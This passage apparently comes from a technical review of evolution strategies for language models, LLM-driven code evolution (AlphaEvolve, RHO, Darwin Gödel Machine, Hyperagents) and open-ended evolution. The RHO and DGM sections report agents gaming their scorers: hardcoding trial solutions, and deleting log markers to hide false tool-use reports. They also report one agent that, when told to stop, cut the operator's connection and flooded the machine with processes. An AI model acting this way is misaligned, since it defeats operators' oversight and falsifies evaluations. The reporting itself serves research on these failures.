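Each perturbation to an m by n weight matrix is built from two smaller matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, which both have only r columns. With r = 1, perturbing a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. All candidates can share the main calculation, with a small correction for each, which made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. The update adds up many of these simple perturbations, so it can still change the matrix in any way.

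The simplification seems to reduce accuracy very little. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that at this width it adds 0.098% to the estimate's sampling noise, assuming the score is nearly linear close to the current weights.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune RWKV-7 language models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. On Countdown, the smallest model reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on one mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on another, but GRPO needed too much memory to run as a baseline for it. RWKV models suit EGGROLL unusually well because they use little memory per answer, which leaves room for more candidates. On Qwen models, which have the more common transformer design, EGGROLL only matched GRPO.

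They also trained a small language model from scratch using only integer arithmetic, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. Evolution got more out of the data here, but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

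### Why 30 candidates might be enough

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a population of 30 may be enough because only a few directions matter in a pretrained model, but they did not test this. The explanation would fit the quadratic example, where 30 perturbations do well if k is 10 and badly if k is a billion.

Ba and colleagues undid the smallest weight changes after training and found that they could remove most of the changes with little loss of accuracy. Many of the changes were therefore unnecessary, but the number that remained may still be large. In the 7-billion-parameter model, one threshold left 7% of the changes in place, which could still be nearly 500 million weights. They also found that larger models could be trained with smaller populations. After 300 updates, a population of 16 trailed one of 64 by 0.035 in reward on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.003 on a 3-billion-parameter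 one. That difference may partly be a ceiling effect, since the larger model's reward was already about 0.9 out of 1.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many random perturbations of a large pretrained model improve it at some task, and that selecting the best perturbed models and combining their answers by vote can rival GRPO, a gradient-based method. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models and found lasting improvements on school mathematics in 12 of them. But Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, matched or exceeded the gains on most reasoning tasks without changing any weights. They added random numbers to the scores from which the model chooses its next word, then used the same selection and voting. The gains may therefore come from varied answers and voting, in which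 case they are little evidence about which weight changes help.

A third explanation is that moving in useless directions does no harm. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) estimates that for every unit of useful movement, fine-tuning moves the weights 15,000 units in irrelevant directions. The ratio expected from geometry is about √(d/n) for d weights and n perturbations, which is close to 15,000 for 7 billion weights and a population of 30. The paper argues that the update still brings the full improvement as long as the score hardly curves in the irrelevant directions. *Hyper-ES* (2026) starts from the same geometry but concludes that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable on large models, so the search should first be narrowed to a few useful directions. The successes with 30 candidates count against the claim that direct evolution strategies are ineffective on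 large models, but narrowing the search could still help.

Flatness around pretrained weights is the best-supported of these explanations, because it accounts for both the large movement and the small loss. It also fits the contrast with EGGROLL's model trained from scratch, where a population of two did much worse than larger ones. But no experiment has isolated the effect of pretraining, and how the scores are rescaled also matters. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes some failures of very small populations to the common practice of rescaling scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two candidates, this turns scores of 51 and 50 into 1 and −1, and it does the same to scores of 90 and 10.

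### Where each method has the advantage

Evolution is the natural choice when the score has no usable gradient, as with the number of legs on a robot or the structure of a formula. It also suits networks that compute in whole numbers and spiking neural networks, whose units either fire or don't. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to spiking networks.

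Evolution also works well when the reward comes only at the end of a long task. In reinforcement learning, a single final reward doesn't show which of the random actions earned it. Salimans and colleagues calculated that the variance of the gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions, so a task with ten times as many actions needs about ten times as many trials for the same precision. An evolution strategy perturbs the weights once per trial, so the number of actions doesn't add to its noise. In Pong, it learned about equally fast whether the network chose an action on every frame or on every fourth. The advantage is less clear for language models, which write long answers and often receive one reward at the end, because GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, still performs competitively there.

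Evolutionary methods like MAP-Elites are useful when an engineer wants many different solutions, such as spare gaits for a damaged robot. The evolution strategy that Salimans's group published in 2017 was not designed to find varied solutions, but it still produced humanoids that walked sideways or backwards, which the group never saw with reinforcement learning.

Evolution is easy to run in parallel because the candidates don't depend on one another. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) claims that the machines don't even need to be synchronized, though it ran each condition only once. Parallelism is no advantage without the hardware for it. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that standard evolution strategies often need many GPU-hours, which means long waits for anyone with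 few processors.

Reinforcement learning does better when useful rewards arrive throughout a trial. If a walking robot stumbles after 400 of 1,000 steps, an evolution strategy uses only the total reward for the trial, while reinforcement learning can connect the drop in reward to the actions just before it. This probably helps explain why evolution strategies needed seven or eight times as much data as reinforcement learning on the hopper and the walker in 2017. The legged metamachines, which crossed nine kinds of outdoor ground, also learned to walk from rewards at every step. No evolved controller in the experiments described here has walked over such varied terrain, though nobody has compared the two methods on the same robot.

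### Combining the two

A hybrid can use evolution for the choices that have no gradient and reinforcement learning for the rest. For example, evolution can generate the bodies while reinforcement learning trains a controller for each. The metamachine project split the work in a similar way, but used Bayesian optimization instead of evolution.

Training each body's controller before scoring can change which body is selected. Suppose body A scores 5 with an untrained controller and 6 after training, while body B scores 3 and then 9. Selection without training keeps A and discards B, even though B is better after training. But training first means each score requires a whole training run, so testing 1,000 bodies at an hour each takes 1,000 hours of computing.

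Evolution can also choose the learning rule. Suppose the corridor robot improves its gain k by adding a times the score's slope at each step, and evolution selects a. Starting from a gain of 1, where the slope is 4, a rule with a = 0.1 moves to 1.4 and scores −2.56. With a = 1 it overshoots to 5 and scores −4, and with a = 0.5 it lands on 3 and scores 0. The winning rule would also find the ideal gain in one step if that gain were 7, so it is more widely useful than any single evolved gain. It would fail on a score with a different curvature, so researchers who evolve learning rules need a range of training tasks. Sarkar and colleagues list learning rules among the established uses of evolution strategies, with examples from 2022 onwards.

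Ba and colleagues trained language models with evolution for half of the training, then with GRPO, a gradient-based method, for the other half. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, this sequence scored 52.3% on competition mathematics with one try and 79.2% with 32. GRPO alone scored 52.9% and 78.0%, and evolution alone scored 49.9% and 78.9%, so the combination nearly matched GRPO with one try and slightly beat both methods with 32. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same sequence scored 76.5% with 32 tries, which was worse than either method alone and worse than the model before either was applied.

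## What changes when a language model writes the variants?

Besides being fine-tuned by evolution, a language model can also act as the variation operator in an evolutionary search over programs. Each step prompts the model to improve an earlier program, then scores the program it returns.

Random changes to a program's text are nearly always harmful. Suppose the corridor robot's controller is the line `return 3 * drift`. Replacing one character at random usually produces something that won't run, such as `retgrn 3 * drift`. Genetic programming avoids this by swapping whole branches of a program's tree, so the resulting programs run. But it picks the branches without regard to what they do.

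Some improvements also need several changes at once. To correct for how fast it is drifting as well as how far it has drifted, the robot has to store its previous reading, subtract it from the current one, and add the weighted difference to the steering command. If random mutation makes each change with a probability of one in 1,000, all three will occur together in about one in a billion offspring. Storing a reading doesn't improve the robot's score by itself, so selection won't preserve that change until the other two appear. A language model trained on a lot of control code can write all three in one edit. The edit may still be useless, so the search still needs scoring and selection.

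### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. To start a run, a person supplies a first program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any candidate one or more scores. The first program can be crude as long as it runs.

The Zarankiewicz problem shows what an evaluation function can look like. In its simplest form, the goal is to fit as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones without any two rows and two columns meeting in four ones. A 3 by 3 grid can hold at most six ones, with the zeros along a diagonal. A candidate program builds a grid. The evaluation function checks every pair of rows against every pair of columns, then returns the number of ones, or zero if it finds a forbidden block.

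AlphaEvolve then repeats six steps:

1. Draw a parent program from the archive, along with several other programs that did well.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores, the description of the problem and instructions for proposing a change.
3. Have a language model write an edit, which lists the exact lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
4. Apply the edit to the parent to make a child.
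5. Run the child on easy test cases, and on harder ones only if it does well enough.
6. Store promising children in the archive with their scores.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the archive can stay varied by using MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind, or "islands", which are populations that evolve mostly separately.

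In 2025 AlphaEvolve used two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many edits quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro produced occasional better ones. Novikov and colleagues show an example edit to a program that trains an image classifier. The model increases the number of blocks in the classifier's network from three to six and, in a different function, switches to a training method that discourages large weights. Its output also includes reasons for both changes.

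With better edits, a search needs to test fewer candidates and can spend more computing on each. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model, so each test had to be quick. AlphaEvolve evolves hundreds of lines with thousands of samples, so it can spend about 100 hours of computing on testing one candidate.

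### AlphaEvolve's results and their checks

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm multiplies 2 by 2 matrices with 7, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 by 4 matrices. Novikov and colleagues call the new method the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in that setting in 56 years. They also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

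Novikov and colleagues published the formulas for their multiplication method, so anyone can check it by expanding them. Results that go beyond a construction need more checking. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies the result.

AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, a circuit in Google's chips, and the training of the language model behind AlphaEvolve. Outsiders can't verify these gains as easily as they can check a formula.

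Later projects have extended the method. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports new results on the grid problem from a system built on OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. The 2026 encryption project adapts AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems, so at least some of those results don't depend on Google's software.

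People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals and scores, because they often discovered hidden constraints only after the search had begun.

### Robot control code

Language models have written both robot controllers and the formulas used to score them during training. In Eureka (2023), a language model wrote such a formula, called a reward function, which was then used to train a robot's controller in simulation by reinforcement learning. The model then revised the formula based on the training results.

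*RHO* (Robotics Harness Optimization; Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) evolves the controller directly. It searches over repositories, each a collection of code files that together control a robot arm. The code calls ready-made services that recognize objects, plan grasps and move the arm.

RHO's variation operator is a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. One mutation can take up to 150 turns, during which the agent tries its code in a simulator, reads the error messages and asks for descriptions of how the scene has changed. The edited repository must earn more reward than its parent on a very small sample of trials. If it does, RHO tests it on a larger set and keeps it as long as it is the best on some trial that no other surviving repository covers. Like MAP-Elites, this rule keeps candidates that are good at one thing but poor on average.

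The main test used seven tasks in Robosuite, a robot simulator, with 100 trials each. The table compares RHO with the previous record holder, CaP-Agent0, in which language models write and correct code during each trial.

| Task | RHO, successes in 100 | CaP-Agent0, successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98 | 97 |
| Stack cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Restack cubes | 54 | 89 |
| Fit a nut | 1 | 0 |
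| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Lift with two arms | 53 | 74 |
| Hand over between arms | 86 | 20 |
| All tasks | 70.0% | 68.3% |

RHO's overall lead is 12 successes in 700, which could easily be chance, and it depends entirely on the handover task. The more important difference is that RHO's finished code controls the arm without rewriting itself or calling a language model for new code, while CaP-Agent0 makes up to 66 calls to a language model per trial. CaP-Agent0's success rate falls to 24% if it has to write its code in one go without visual feedback. RHO's search used only ten of the 100 trials for each task. The final code succeeded on 49 of those 70 training trials, also 70%, so there is no sign that it was overfitted to them.

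RHO did better on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects or changes the instructions in familiar simulated tasks. It succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 trials, against 18.2% for CaP-Agent0. π0.5 and OpenVLA, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, succeeded in 12.8% and 0%.

The Robosuite run took 200 generations and cost $2,821. A single session with the same coding agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, cost $3.19 and reached 30%. Elmaaroufi and colleagues conclude that evolution is necessary to close the gap. But the evolutionary run cost about 880 times as much, so it would be fairer to compare it with the best program from about 880 separate sessions.

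In early runs the agents cheated by writing solutions for specific trials into their code. When told to stop, one agent cut off the operator's remote connection and overloaded the computer by starting endless copies of a process. Elmaaroufi and colleagues concluded that instructions were not enough, so they moved the agents into an isolated workspace without the scoring code and rejected any child that altered protected files.

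All the tests were in simulation. Elmaaroufi and colleagues expect the code to work on real arms after they adjust its constants and vision services, but they have not yet tested this prediction about the reality gap.

### Coding agents that edit themselves

RHO's coding agent improves robot code but doesn't change its own. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), coding agents edit their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on a benchmark instead.

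The run starts with one simple agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, DGM picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code to produce a child. DGM tests the child on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

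After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Among other changes, the agents could now replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. Part of the gain probably comes from the extra computation that several attempts require.

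SWE-bench has since lost credibility. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute, also rates the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). These faults cast more doubt on DGM's absolute scores than on its improvement, because the first and last agents used the same language model. DGM's gain on Polyglot, which is less likely to have been in the training data, supports the same conclusion.

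DGM's agents also exploited flaws in their scoring. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would stop falsely reporting tool use. The score relied on markers in the agents' logs that showed real tool use. One agent got a top score by removing the markers, so the false reports remained but could no longer be detected.

### What Hyperagents makes editable

DGM's agents could rewrite their tools and working methods, but not the step that decided what to improve. People had written that step as a long prompt about programming problems, and every agent used the same one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made this step editable in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent's instructions were a single sentence telling it to modify any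 part of the code.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as DGM did. Zhang and colleagues also had hyperagents predict whether a conference would accept a research paper and write reward functions, as Eureka did, for a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on new test tasks over five runs. The maximum score for paper review is 1.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
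|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zero scores for paper review make the progress look larger than it was. The first agent scored 0 because its answers weren't in the required format, while random guessing would score about 0.5, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant in either task, so the fairest reading is that they achieved similar results without needing people to adapt them.

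The robot rewards are a better sign of general skill. During evolution, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward, but in the test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Their rewards almost always made the robot jump, while those from the adapted DGM often made it just stand tall.

Some hyperagents added a record of past scores and a memory of what had gone wrong. According to one note, the latest version was accepting 94% of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far. To test whether such additions helped elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues moved evolved meta agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and kept the meta agents fixed. In 50 iterations, the evolved meta agents produced task agents that scored 0.620. In the typical run, the original meta agent produced none that scored above 0.

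The advantage shrank in longer runs where the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 iterations, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.640 and those without it scored 0.610, but the difference was not significant. Experience gave them a faster start, but the experiment doesn't show that it raised their final scores.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of agents to design optimization algorithms. It reports that, after 100 steps, the agents' algorithms outperformed hand-designed ones on three kinds of problem. Each algorithm's score is the improvement it achieves divided by the largest improvement possible, so it can't exceed 1, just as the one-gain controller couldn't score above 0.

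### Where the gain comes from

A better language model gives better results from the same search, as Novikov and colleagues observed with AlphaEvolve. RHO's final success rate on Robosuite was 70% with GPT-5.5, 62% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35% with Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that runs locally. However, the coding tools around the models also differed.

The evolved code contributes something of its own, which Zhang and colleagues showed by running DGM's first and best agents with other language models:

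| Language model | First agent on SWE-bench | Best evolved agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during evolution | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Replacing Claude 3.5 with 3.7 did not improve the first agent's score but raised the evolved agent's by 9.5 points. The effect of changing the model therefore depends on the agent's code. The improvements also carried over between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score.

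DGM and Hyperagents give only limited evidence for the archive. Both systems did worse without it, and two ancestors of DGM's best agent scored below their own parents. But the versions without an archive always built on the newest agent, even if it was worse than the one before. The comparison therefore shows that throwing away good agents is harmful, but not that a varied archive is better than keeping only the best agent found so far.

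The search may do no better than asking the model for many independent programs and keeping the best. Evolutionary requests are longer because they include earlier programs and their results. Suppose an evolutionary request uses 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and an independent one uses 5,000. Twenty evolutionary requests then use as many tokens as 120 independent ones. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 programs is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 120 is 2.6 above it. Evolution therefore has to raise the average score by 0.7 standard deviations to match independent sampling.

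*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares evolution with independent sampling, using 600 logged runs of three evolutionary methods on five optimization tasks. Matching the methods by number of requests had given evolution about six times the token budget of independent sampling. With equal numbers of tokens, and without programs that exploited errors in the scorer, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on the same task, it won by 23 to 28%. The pattern held with a second language model, but the size of the advantage changed with a third model.

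*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared two simple methods with a purpose-built evolutionary system on the same budget. One method sampled programs from the model independently, and the other showed the model some of its earlier programs that had run successfully. In every setting tested, at least one of the two matched or beat the evolutionary system. Changing how a person had framed the problem, which determined the programs the search could reach, improved the results more than changing the search method did.

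Rankings based on a single budget can mislead as well. In Oved, Pony and colleagues' *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), one method ranked worst on a task when run once but best when run 40 times. On another task, stopping each run well before the usual number of iterations and starting a new one gave better scores.

These comparisons are strong evidence that some published gains came from extra computation. But they cover optimization problems in which one good answer is enough, whereas the programs in RHO and DGM have to work across many tasks, so they don't establish whether extra computation explains those gains too. An equal-cost test on a robot controller would be simple to design and, at RHO's prices, would take a few thousand dollars.

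The scorer's contribution is harder to isolate, since no search can run without one. AlphaEvolve can take on only problems that a computer can grade, which Novikov and colleagues count as a limitation. But this restriction also explains much of their success, because a language model often proposes wrong answers, and a scorer that reliably rejects them lets the search find one correct construction among thousands of doubtful suggestions.

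### What stays fixed

Each system lets the search rewrite some code and keeps the rest of the process out of its reach.

| System | What the search can change | What stays fixed during a run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program and, optionally, the prompts | The language models' weights, the evaluation function, the rest of the program, the computing budget |
| RHO | The robot's control code | The language model's weights, the simulator and its rewards, the vision and grasping services, the number of generations |
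| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and working methods | The language models' weights, the benchmarks, the rules for choosing parents, the 80 iterations |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for making improvements | The language models' weights, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents |

None of these searches changes the weights of its language model, which contain most of what the system can draw on when it writes an edit. AlphaEvolve helped Google train its models faster, but a run does not change the weights of the models it uses. Zhang and colleagues imagine a later DGM that rewrites its own training program and retrains its model. They left this out because of the computing it would need.

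Zhang and colleagues write that their hyperagent results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In preliminary tests, they let hyperagents change the search's method for selecting parents. They kept the evaluator fixed for safety, to keep runs comparable, and because an agent that could edit its own evaluator could give itself a perfect score.

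## Has any artificial system evolved open-endedly?

A few tiny simulated systems satisfy published definitions of open-ended evolution, but no artificial system has produced novelty on a scale close to that of biological evolution, which has produced an estimated trillion species of microbe alone. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) concluded in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* that artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in computers and machines, had not yet achieved this degree of open-endedness. Language models have since greatly widened the range of things such systems can invent, but their runs are short, and researchers still disagree about what would count as success.

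### Why novelty alone is not enough

Endless novelty is not enough to make a system open-ended. A program that counts upwards prints a new number at every step, but it is not open-ended. A less crude example is a system that Hintze described in 2019. It keeps generating new entities, but they are statistically so alike that Packard and colleagues call the resulting diversity trivial.

A definition therefore has to specify which novelty matters. Packard and colleagues list four things that an open-ended system might keep producing:

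- interesting new kinds of entities and interactions
- changes in evolvability, which is how readily a lineage can adapt
- major transitions, in which reproducing entities join into a larger whole that reproduces as a unit, as cells did in animals
- new meanings, as when users of a web service combine its tags in new ways

They reached no consensus on how best to divide up the subject, and concede that "interesting" is vague and subjective. An earlier list, from a workshop in York, also included ongoing growth in complexity. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) treats the three qualities in its title as intertwined parts of open-endedness.

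In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and his colleagues proposed a statistical test for open-ended evolution. Their evolutionary activity statistics keep a tally for each component of a system, such as a gene or a whole program, that grows for as long as the component persists. A system passes if new components keep building up larger tallies than chance would produce. The counting program fails because each number appears once and then disappears. In 2003, Alastair Channon reported that Geb, his simulated world of competing creatures, passed a version of this test.

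López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, point out two weaknesses in these tallies. Researchers have to choose the components in advance, and the tallies do not show when a component takes on a new function. For example, animals probably used feathers for warmth before they used them to fly, but a tally of feathers would not show that change.

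### Definitions without a judgement of interest

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) avoids the word "interesting". A finite machine that follows a fixed rule and receives no outside input must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. A row of w cells, each 0 or 1, has 2ʷ possible states, so a row of three cells repeats within eight steps.

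Adams and colleagues call part of a larger system open-ended if it meets two conditions. It must run without repeating for longer than any isolated system of the same size could under a fixed rule, and its sequence of states must be one that no such isolated system could produce. A three-bit counter fails because it returns to 0 after eight steps, which is the limit for an isolated three-bit system.

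The experiments used rows of three to seven cells. In one version, the row's rule changed over time, depending on the row's own state and the state of a second row, which served as its environment. The table shows the percentage of sampled cases that met both conditions.

| Cells in the row | Environment half as wide | Environment equally wide | Environment 2.5 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 28.14 |
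| 5 | 0 | 3.41 | 8.64 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.06 | 5.34 |

A larger environment helped in every case. But the definition is weak, since a system of seven cells can meet it by going more than 128 steps without repeating. Adams and colleagues say explicitly that complexity need not increase.

López-Díaz and colleagues' own measure conflicts with this approach. The measure is zero for a system that never returns to an earlier pattern, and it rises when a system settles into one lasting cycle after another. They present it as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness, not as a complete test.

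*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. The system's output must remain novel, meaning that the observer is less certain about later output than about current output. It must also be learnable, meaning that what the observer has seen so far helps to predict what comes next. The counting program's output isn't novel, because anyone who has worked out the rule can predict every later number, and random noise isn't learnable. Open-endedness in this sense can be measured, for instance by testing how well people predict the system, but the result depends on the observer. A system can stop being open-ended for an observer who can no longer learn from it.

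Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that output can be novel and learnable without making the system any more capable. They measure how much an agent has to know about its environment to earn a given reward ρ on average:

$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\;\mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A)$$

Here θ is the unknown facts about the environment, A is the agent's action, and r̄ is the average reward from that action. I(θ; A) measures how much information about θ the action reflects, and "inf" gives the least information needed to earn an average reward of ρ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this minimum growing in proportion to time.

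A machine with ten settings is not open-ended, because specifying the best setting takes at most 3.3 bits. A game that gives the player whatever reward they name is not open-ended either. Its rewards have no upper limit, but the player doesn't need to know anything to get them.

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that does qualify. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value that is added to the reward when the switch is on. The values average −1, so a player who knows nothing about them should leave every switch off, but their standard deviation is 1, so about one in six is positive. Learning a switch's value exactly raises the expected reward by about 0.083, so raising it by 10 takes about 120 switches, and there are always more to learn about.

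A variant whose average reward can never exceed 1 also qualifies. So under this definition, neither open-ended learning nor unbounded reward implies the other. However, the theory covers agents that repeatedly choose an action and receive a reward, not populations that reproduce.

### From Tierra to the predator-prey robots

The best-known early attempt was Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. Short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory, and random errors changed the copies. The programs competed for space and processor time, but nobody scored them. Ray's first program was 80 instructions long. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to them. These ecological interactions were new, and Ray had not designed them, but the runs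 eventually produced only minor variations.

Avida, a later platform, gives its self-copying programs extra processor time for performing logical operations. In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski and his co-workers rewarded nine operations, and the hardest one evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only the hardest, it evolved in none of 50, because its evolution had depended on simpler operations that were no longer rewarded. But the researchers had chosen which operations to reward, so a program that could perform all nine would get no extra processor time for a tenth.

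Geb has no fitness function, because its creatures succeed or fail in competition with one another. When Channon enlarged the world and allowed bigger neural networks, the most complex creatures became more complex, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the smaller of the two limits, world size and network size. Doubling both limits therefore adds the same amount of complexity each time. If that amount is one unit, ten more units require limits 1,024 times as large.

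Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, uses an explicit score that doesn't depend on the goal. They tested it on a robot in a simulated maze, where scoring robots by their straight-line distance to the goal traps the search in dead ends near the goal. Novelty search scores a robot by the average distance from its stopping point to the nearest stopping points of earlier robots. If the three nearest are 2, 3 and 4 centimetres away, the robot scores 3. Novelty search solved the harder of two mazes in 39 of 40 runs, while the search based on distance to the goal solved it in 3 of 40.

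The result shows that pursuing a goal directly can prevent a search from reaching it. It doesn't show endless invention, because a maze has a limited number of distinguishable places to stop, and people chose the stopping point as the measure of difference between robots. In *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics* (2010), Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag used the same mazes but rewarded robots for experiencing a wide variety of sensor and motor readings. Their hundred best robots visited 13% of the medium maze's squares at least ten times, compared with 21% for novelty search. Counting every robot produced during the runs, their method reached 55% and novelty search 49%.

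Lisa Soros and Stanley built the simulated world Chromaria in 2014 to test which conditions open-ended evolution requires. One proposed condition is a minimum criterion, a standard that an individual must meet before it can reproduce. In Chromaria, coloured creatures must find a spot that matches their colours. They then become part of the landscape, which gives later creatures new colours to match. The world can keep producing new patterns and new routes to them, but matching colours remains the only way to reproduce.

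*Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (Kachler and Miras, 2023) applied a minimum criterion to simulated robots. Thirty identical spider-shaped robots moved around a walled square, starting as 14 predators and 16 prey. All used the same gait, which the researchers had evolved beforehand with an ordinary fitness function. A small neural network controlled whether a robot steered left or right and which of two tags it wore. Robots could perceive only opponents with the same tag as their own.

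A predator that caught a robot reproduced, and its offspring took over the victim's body. When the hungriest predator died, the nearest prey reproduced if it was close enough. A third of the new controllers were random, and the rest were mutated copies of a parent's controller.

Each of the ten runs lasted 6,000 seconds. Of the predators that caught anything, 72.5% had inherited their controllers, more than the two-thirds that chance would produce. They closed in on prey at an average of 1.95 centimetres per second, while prey moved away from predators at 0.67. Of the prey that were caught, 65% had inherited their controllers, so evolution had not made prey better at escaping than prey with random controllers.

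Kachler and Miras conclude that open-ended evolution can take place in such a setting. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that one species learned to hunt without anyone scoring it. They acknowledge that there was no arms race in which each side's progress drove the other's. An arms race could not have gone far, because each network chose among only four outputs, left or right with either tag.

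They also attribute the predators' success to their clear criterion for reproduction, which was catching prey. Prey reproduced by being near a dying predator, so even prey that had failed to escape could reproduce. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody tested it by removing the predators' criterion. Prey, unlike predators, also did not die of age or hunger, which could also have mattered.

### Evolving the problems too

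A maze or a list of nine operations offers only a finite challenge, so later systems generate new problems as they run. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolves obstacle courses together with two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional simulation. The program makes altered copies of existing courses, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard, and trains a walker on each. A walker can also replace the one on another course if it performs better there, so a skill learned on one course can help solve another.

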